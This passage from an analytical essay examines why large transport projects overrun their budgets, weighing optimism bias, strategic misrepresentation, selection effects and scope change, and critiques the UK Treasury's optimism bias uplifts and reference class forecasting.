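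Eliasson also explains why scope grows without assuming that anyone lied at the start. Swedish governments seldom cancel a project once it has entered the national plan. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is essential can then demand extras, and managers who mainly want to get the job done have little reason to look for savings. The Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds the projects, gains little by understating costs, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters do have a motive to understate them, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project in the plan before anyone has assessed it properly. Eliasson, who works for both the agency and Linköping University, doubts that anyone can establish how much each cause contributes.

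Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, object that Flyvbjerg's use of interviews makes his thesis impossible to refute. Planners who admit to lying confirm it, and those who deny lying can be accused of lying to the researchers too. This is a sound objection to the interviews, but not to every possible test. An internal estimate well above the published one would be evidence of deceit whatever the planners said.

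Osland and Strand also challenge Flyvbjerg's phrase "survival of the unfittest", by which he means that the projects with the most flattering forecasts win approval. He had no data on the rejected projects, so he could not know whether their forecasts were any more honest. In Norway, Osland and Strand found little sign that flattering numbers help projects win approval. Politicians gave cost-benefit results little weight and cared more about spreading roads fairly between regions. In Kristiansand, the planners recommended a cheap road scheme, the city council preferred a more expensive one, and the national government sided with the council. Of eight completed road projects in one review, five had cost less than their estimates. That sample is small, and Osland and Strand accept that misrepresentation occurs in some Norwegian cases. Their evidence is stronger against a universal law than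 against Flyvbjerg's account of, say, American transit.

Love and colleagues later attacked the other half of Flyvbjerg's explanation, the planning fallacy. In 2019 they blamed a "compulsion to theorize" for the habit of using it to explain almost everything a project does. The warning is reasonable, since optimism and bad luck can produce the same overrun. But the case for the planning fallacy does not depend only on Flyvbjerg's data. Kahneman and other psychologists have found it in experiments, where nobody has a budget to win. The experiments cannot show how much of a 45 percent overrun on a railway it accounts for.

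### Selection

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that selection can produce average overruns even when nothing goes wrong with the estimates or the project, as the explanations above all assume it does. Suppose that five road schemes are equally useful and each will cost 100. Honest engineers estimate them at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, so the average estimate is exactly right. A government with money for two schemes picks the two with the lowest estimates, budgets 170 and pays 200, an overrun of 18 percent. This happens without optimism or deception, because the government chose the schemes whose costs the engineers happened to underestimate. It never finds out that the two with the highest estimates would have come in under budget, because it doesn't build them.

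Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. Forecasts are unbiased if they match true payoffs on average across all candidate projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that even unbiased forecasts will, on average, exceed the true payoffs of the chosen projects if a higher forecast makes approval at all more likely. They also proved that a stricter threshold for approval increases this average overestimate.

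To see how large the selection effect could be, they took 461 schemes that had competed for places in Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values. They added random errors to create forecasts, picked the 100 schemes with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs, and compared the forecasts with the true values. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent produced an average cost overrun of about 15 percent, and errors of 50 percent produced an overrun of about 30 percent. When they enlarged the pool tenfold, set the errors at 40 percent and selected only one scheme in ten, the forecast costs of the selected schemes were almost 40 percent too low. Average overruns in 21 published studies they cite ranged from 0 to 50 percent.

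The 2002 inference fails because selecting projects on unbiased forecasts can still produce biased results, so the bias does not show that anyone lied or even was too optimistic. Eliasson and Fosgerau add that it does not rule out either explanation, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Their simulations also depend on forecasts having a real influence on which projects are chosen. The Norwegian studies suggest that cost-benefit ratios sometimes have very little influence, although Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost alone nearly always matters because money is scarce. The simulations report average errors, so they do not show whether selection by itself would put as many as 86 percent of projects over budget.

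Selection and deception are hard to separate because competition for funds strengthens both. Flyvbjerg's team speculated in 2002 that roads overrun less than railways because American states receive most highway money by formula, while rail projects often have to win a vote or a grant, which gives promoters a reason to understate costs. But competition also favours projects whose estimates are too low by chance.

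### The development banks

If optimism is part of human nature, it should appear wherever people make forecasts. In *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals*, Parra López (2026) looked for it in 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, using completion reports issued between 2000 and 2024.

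| Measure, averaged by project | Roads | Other transport |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun (%) | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Traffic above forecast (%) | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Flyvbjerg and Bester, by comparison, had found overruns of 24 percent for roads and 40 percent for rail, with rail traffic 34 percent below forecast. Parra López also compared each project's expected rate of return to society with the rate calculated after completion, and found no significant difference between the averages at project level. He credits the banks' rules, under which the borrowing country promotes and builds the project, while the bank appraises it and must publish a review afterwards. Since forecasts are much better when the appraiser is not the promoter, he concludes that strategic misrepresentation explains more of the bias elsewhere than psychology does.

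The comparison is useful, but it cannot support so strong a conclusion. The banks finance few projects that use very complex technologies, such as high-speed rail, which are especially prone to overruns. Many reports also lack cost or traffic figures. The World Bank's non-road projects that do have them earned better ratings than its portfolio as a whole, so the true results for its non-road projects are probably worse than those reported. The cost averages are sensitive to outliers. When Parra López counted each section of a project separately, the mean overrun rose to 29.5 percent for roads and 18.4 percent for other transport, largely because some road repairs needed far more work than planned. The rates of return after completion are partly forecasts, because the banks calculate them about a year after the work ends, when most of the benefits are still to come.

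Delays are harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Road works finished 21 months late on average and other works almost 25 months late, under the same rules that supposedly removed the bias. Forecasters with no reason to lie about costs may still be optimistic about dates. Ika and Feeny (2022), in *Optimism Bias and World Bank Project Performance*, also reached a less favourable result. They compared expected rates of return at approval and closure for more than 2,800 World Bank projects appraised between 1960 and 2019, and classed about 60 percent as prone to optimism bias. Their sample starts four decades earlier, when the gap between expected and actual returns was wider, which may explain part of the difference.

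### Telling the explanations apart

More data on overruns will not settle the question, because all the explanations predict overruns. They differ in what researchers should find elsewhere.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Forecasters who gain nothing from approval also estimate too low, and believe their figures |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Forecasters privately expect higher costs than they publish |
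| Selection | Estimates are right on average across all candidates, including the rejected ones |
| Scope change | The design as approved, priced again later, costs about what the planners estimated |

Rejected projects have no final cost, so selection is difficult to test directly. Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a partial test that needs only completed projects. If each forecast is the true payoff plus an error, selection implies that forecasts will be most inflated for the projects that turn out worst, because to be approved, a poor project needed a forecast that happened to be too favourable. Uniform optimism without selection would inflate all forecasts equally. Finding this pattern would show that selection contributed to the overruns, but not that it was the only cause.

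A fresh estimate made after approval should also help distinguish these explanations. If selection alone caused the overruns, the new estimate would be right on average, because the chance underestimates that helped the project win approval would not recur, whereas optimistic planners would tend to estimate too low again. Swedish estimates made at the final go-ahead are close to this kind of fresh estimate. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, Eliasson found that final costs exceeded these estimates by only 4 percent on average, with a median of 1 percent. But this doesn't single out selection, because by that stage planners have also fixed the design and surveyed the ground, which leaves less room for optimism or changes of scope, and promoters whose project is already safe have little reason to lie about its cost.

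## How the UK Treasury corrects cost estimates for optimism bias

Since 2003 the UK Treasury has told public bodies to add a percentage to their cost estimates, called an optimism bias uplift, to offset the underestimation seen in past projects. The rule is in the Green Book, the government's guidance on weighing the costs, benefits and risks of spending proposals.

Before that, the Treasury allowed for risk in its discount rate, the annual percentage by which appraisers reduce future costs and benefits. According to Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), the old rate of 6 percent included a hidden margin for risk. The margin was the same for every kind of project, and it made projects with late costs look better than they were, because a higher discount rate reduces future costs as well as benefits.

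### Mott MacDonald's percentages

The Treasury commissioned the review from Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy. The consultants looked for projects from the previous 20 years that had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices. The Treasury supplied a list of 60 projects and the consultants found another 20, but only 50 of the 80 had enough information to analyse. Capital costs exceeded the estimate by an average of 47 percent on projects the government had bought in the traditional way rather than through private finance. Mott MacDonald proposed an upper and a lower bound for optimism bias in each type of project.

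| Project type | Average recorded overrun (%) | Upper bound (%) | Lower bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Non-standard buildings | 51 | 51 | 4 |
| Standard civil engineering | 44 | 44 | 3 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66 | 66 | 6 |
| Equipment and development | 214 | 200 | 10 |

Most new roads count as standard civil engineering, but the Jubilee line extension of the London Underground was non-standard because it needed innovative tunnelling close to the Palace of Westminster.

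The name "upper bound" is misleading because, except for equipment, the upper bounds are the average overruns in the sample, so some projects must have gone well past them. The lower bounds are levels that a well-managed project should aim for by the time it awards the contract. The sample has few projects of each type, and a single project greatly inflated the average for equipment. Most of the estimates date from before the decision to build, which makes the overruns look larger than Flyvbjerg's.

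The consultants used "optimism bias" for the whole percentage gap between estimate and outcome, so their uplifts cover deception and bad luck as well as honest optimism. The consultants did not publish the distribution of overruns behind the averages, so a department that adds 66 percent to its estimate cannot tell how likely the project is to exceed the raised estimate.

### Reference class forecasting

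Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, supplied those probabilities for the Department for Transport, working with the consultancy COWI. In reference class forecasting, a planner chooses a group of similar completed projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, and plots their overruns. If *F(u)* is the share of those projects that overran by *u* or less, and the funder accepts a probability *r* of going over budget, the uplift is the value of *u* at which

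F(u) = 1 − r

In the road data, 80 percent of projects overran by 32 percent or less. A funder who accepts a one-in-five chance of overrun would therefore budget £132 million for a project estimated at £100 million, and one who accepts an even chance would budget £115 million. These budgets are based on how past projects turned out, so the funder doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. Kahneman's curriculum team could have made the same kind of comparison with past projects but didn't.

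For a £300 million metro, the guidance gives a budget of £504 million at a 20 percent risk, but that is the budget for a 10 percent risk. The correct figure for a 20 percent risk is £471 million.

Flyvbjerg used 252 projects from Europe and North America. Of the 172 roads, 128 were British, but only 3 of the 46 railways and 4 of the 34 bridges and tunnels were. He found no significant difference between British and foreign railways, but three British cases were too few to detect anything but a very large difference. He relied on judgement where data were missing, and he put cycle paths in the same class as motorways.

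Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that now holds Flyvbjerg's database, revised the uplifts in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). The report used data on 977 roads, 355 railways and 117 bridges and tunnels, and added uplifts for schedules, benefits and operating costs. The table compares the earlier and revised capital-cost uplifts at the final business case, when the government decides whether to build.

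| Project type | 2004, 50% risk | 2004, 20% risk | 2020, 50% risk | 2020, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% |

The rail uplift for a 50 percent chance of overrun halved between 2004 and 2020, presumably because the new sample contains rail projects with smaller overruns. The 2020 figures apply to a base cost without contingency, while the 2004 estimates may have included some. Removing contingency should make overruns larger, so this difference does not explain the fall. For British roads, Oxford Global Projects recommended using British data alone, which give uplifts of 18 and 37 percent.

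The update also covers earlier stages of planning. At a 20 percent risk, the uplift for rail is 60 percent at the final business case, 77 percent at the outline case before it and 121 percent at the first, strategic case. At a 50 percent risk, it is 19 percent at all three. The consultants suggest that early estimates act as an anchor, so planners of a typical project barely revise them. But the 20 percent risk uplift is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline case than at the final one, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic case, for roads, railways, buildings, and bridges and tunnels alike. Four separate sets of projects are unlikely to produce the same differences, so the consultants seem to have estimated one adjustment and applied it to every type.

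### The Green Book in 2026

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (February 2026) requires appraisers to raise their cost and time estimates and lower their benefit estimates at the start of an appraisal. They should base the adjustment on the average forecast errors of their own organisation or of similar public bodies. If an organisation has no such evidence, it can use the Treasury's generic percentages.

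Those percentages are still Mott MacDonald's. The Treasury put them online in April 2013 as *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), and in June 2026 the worked example in its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still took its uplift from that guidance. A scheme planned today may therefore use an uplift based on projects from the 1980s and 1990s, even though Mott MacDonald thought estimates were already improving.

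The example is a non-standard civil engineering scheme with an estimated cost of £100 million. The appraisers first add the upper bound of 66 percent, which brings the total to £166 million. Later they identify a risk that would cost £30 million, and find a measure costing £10 million that fully prevents it. They then recalculate:

remaining uplift = £66m − £30m = £36m

cost of scheme = £100m + £10m = £110m

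No other identified risks remain, so the contingency is £36 million and the total is £146 million. Spending £10 million has reduced the provision by £20 million.

This favours the promoter. The example gives no probability for the risk. If the risk had a one-in-three chance of happening, preventing it would save £10 million on average, and the measure would only break even. The 66 percent is also an average from past projects, whose managers presumably prevented some risks too, so deducting the full value of each prevented risk partly counts the effect of prevention twice.

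Under the Green Book, a department uses the contingency to judge what reserves it may need, but should not normally allocate it to the project. Flyvbjerg had warned in 2004 that projects tend to spend the budget available to them, so an uplift meant to cover overruns could cause them.

### How promoters can reduce an uplift

The guidance behind the generic percentages, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, tells appraisers to start at the upper bound and reduce it as they deal with the causes of past overruns. Each cause has a weight *w*, its share of the past overrun, and a mitigation factor *m*, which runs from 0 for no mitigation to 1 for complete mitigation:

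reduced uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of w × m)

In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts with an uplift of 51 percent. Its promoters claim to have dealt fully with four causes and with 40 percent of a fifth, an inadequate business case. This reduces the uplift by about 24 percent, from 51 percent to 39 percent. The promoters spend £890,000 on managing the risks, and the forecast falls by about £11 million. One of the measures, considering only contractors who have built this kind of hospital before, costs nothing and removes about £2.5 million.

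The weights are less precise than they look, because they depend on how Mott MacDonald's interviewees interpreted each overrun. The mitigation factors also depend on judgement, and promoters who were too optimistic about the cost will probably be too optimistic about how well they have managed the risks. HM Treasury does ask for clear evidence and independent verification before any reduction in the uplift. Flyvbjerg wanted a tougher rule, under which planners would reduce an uplift only on firm evidence, such as audits of completed projects showing that overruns had fallen. He allowed exceptions for individual schemes, for example where a higher cost per mile than on earlier railways showed that the estimate already included the risks.

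On HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, even the full 66 percent uplift would have been too small. An article on the LSE blogs says the estimate for main civil construction, the largest construction item, rose 85 percent, from an initial £5,751 million to £10,667 million in a 2020 National Audit Office report. Adding 66 percent to the initial estimate gives about £9,550 million. The higher figure was also a forecast, because main construction had not started when the National Audit Office reported. The government's 2013 economic case had also tested a 41 percent uplift on HS2's operating costs, Mott MacDonald's upper bound for outsourcing contracts. The benefits still looked likely to exceed the costs, but this test offered little protection against the rise in construction costs.

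### The Edinburgh tram

Critics of reference class forecasting often cite the Edinburgh tram, the first project to use the 2004 uplifts. Flyvbjerg described the forecast in his 2006 article. The promoter of the proposed Line 2 had estimated a base cost of £255 million, or about £320 million with contingency. The engineering firm Arup added the 57 percent rail uplift to the base cost and got £400 million. The line's cost should have had an 80 percent chance of staying within that amount. The critics compare these figures with the £776 million the city's tram eventually cost.

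The figures cover different work and are in different prices. Line 2 was to run from the city centre to the airport and Newbridge. The tram that opened in 2014 follows most of that route but does not reach Newbridge, and the £776 million also paid for moving pipes and cables along the route to Leith, which was part of Line 1. The final cost is in the prices of the years when the city spent the money, while the uplift does not account for inflation.

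These differences probably do not explain the whole gap, so the forecast was very likely too low. Arup had warned that it might be, because Line 2 was at an earlier stage than the uplifts were designed for. The 2020 uplift for a railway at the strategic stage would have given a forecast of about £564 million. Because one project in five should exceed an 80th percentile forecast, a single overrun is not enough to judge whether the method works.

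### Statistical objections and tests

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that reference class forecasting assumes that overruns are normally distributed and relies on their mean. Flyvbjerg's team replied that the method uses the recorded distribution, whatever its shape. The 2004 uplifts support this reply, since they are percentiles read from a curve of actual overruns.

The critics are right, however, that the mean must be used carefully. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance treats the average overrun as the level that half of projects exceed, which is true only of a symmetrical distribution. It also advises that a funder with many projects can use the uplift that leaves a 50 percent chance of overrun, because savings on some projects will pay for overruns on others. The savings will fall short if the distribution has a fat tail of large overruns. In the 2020 data, the median overrun for rail is 19 percent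 and the mean is 30 percent, even after the consultants discarded the top and bottom 5 percent of projects. With the median uplift, a department building 100 railways estimated at £100 million each would set aside £11.9 billion but spend about £13 billion. Oxford Global Projects recommends this trimmed mean for cost-benefit analysis, but trimming removes the most damaging overruns.

Another objection is that the reference class mixes unlike projects. This is a serious problem for British railways, where a city tram shares its uplift with high-speed lines. Even the 2020 update has only 18 British rail projects, so a narrower class would leave too few to estimate an 80th percentile. The critics also fear that generous uplifts encourage overestimating, since a manager with a padded budget will look efficient. Flyvbjerg accepted that the uplifts would be more than adequate for some projects,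 and wanted promoters to keep other reasons to control costs.

Tests of accuracy mostly favour the method. Oxford Global Projects reviewed them in 2019, but it is not a neutral judge because it supplies the uplifts. In one of the better tests, Bayram and Al-Jibouri built forecasts from three-quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects and tested them on the rest. Reference class forecasts were more accurate than conventional estimates, particularly before the design was finished, although other statistical methods did better afterwards. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat two standard techniques on 56 construction projects. It did best when the reference class came from the same company, which supports the critics' point about unlike projects.

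Some of the evidence in the review is much weaker. The review credits the method with improving the chance that offshore wind farms finish within budget, on the grounds that two studies recommended larger budgets for them, but any larger budget would improve that chance. It cites no test of whether the 2004 uplifts made the budgets of British transport schemes more accurate.

### Uplifts and dishonest estimates

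An uplift is suited to correcting honest optimism. If planners consistently estimate two-thirds of the true cost and do not change their habits, adding 50% to every estimate will be right on average. An uplift can also correct budgets for the selection effect, because the reference class consists of projects that won approval. But it does not change which projects win approval, because if the same percentage is added to every railway's estimate, the railway with the lowest estimate still has the lowest.

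Promoters who understate costs on purpose can offset an uplift by submitting even lower estimates. Suppose a railway will really cost £157 million and ministers will approve nothing above £130 million. Without an uplift, a dishonest promoter submits £130 million. If the department adds 57 percent, the promoter submits £82 million and still gets approval. If an honest promoter submits £157 million, the department raises it to £246 million and ministers reject the project.

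Flyvbjerg and COWI's interviews with 13 officials, consultants and project managers for the 2004 guidance suggest that this danger is real. Several interviewees described local authorities as playing a game in which low budgets were rewarded. "You are in when you are in," one said of getting a business case accepted. Almost all the interviewees confirmed that some of the underbudgeting was deliberate, but most attributed more of it to routine than to an intent to cheat. The authorities had little reason to look for risks, because central government generally paid for the large schemes and no major scheme had lost its funding over an overrun once its business case had been accepted.

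Flyvbjerg therefore recommended changing the incentives as well as adding the uplifts. He wanted local authorities to pay part of any overrun where possible, and the department to reward promoters who estimated realistically and penalise those who did not. He also suggested an independent unit to review the larger schemes.

Each of these remedies has difficulties. Local authorities already had to pay up to 25 percent of the cost of a new light railway, and the interviewees doubted they could afford a share of the overruns too. A reviewer can stop a bad scheme only if ministers accept the verdict. In 2004 the government was committed to building about 25 new tram lines by 2010, so the department that checked the estimates also wanted the schemes to go ahead.
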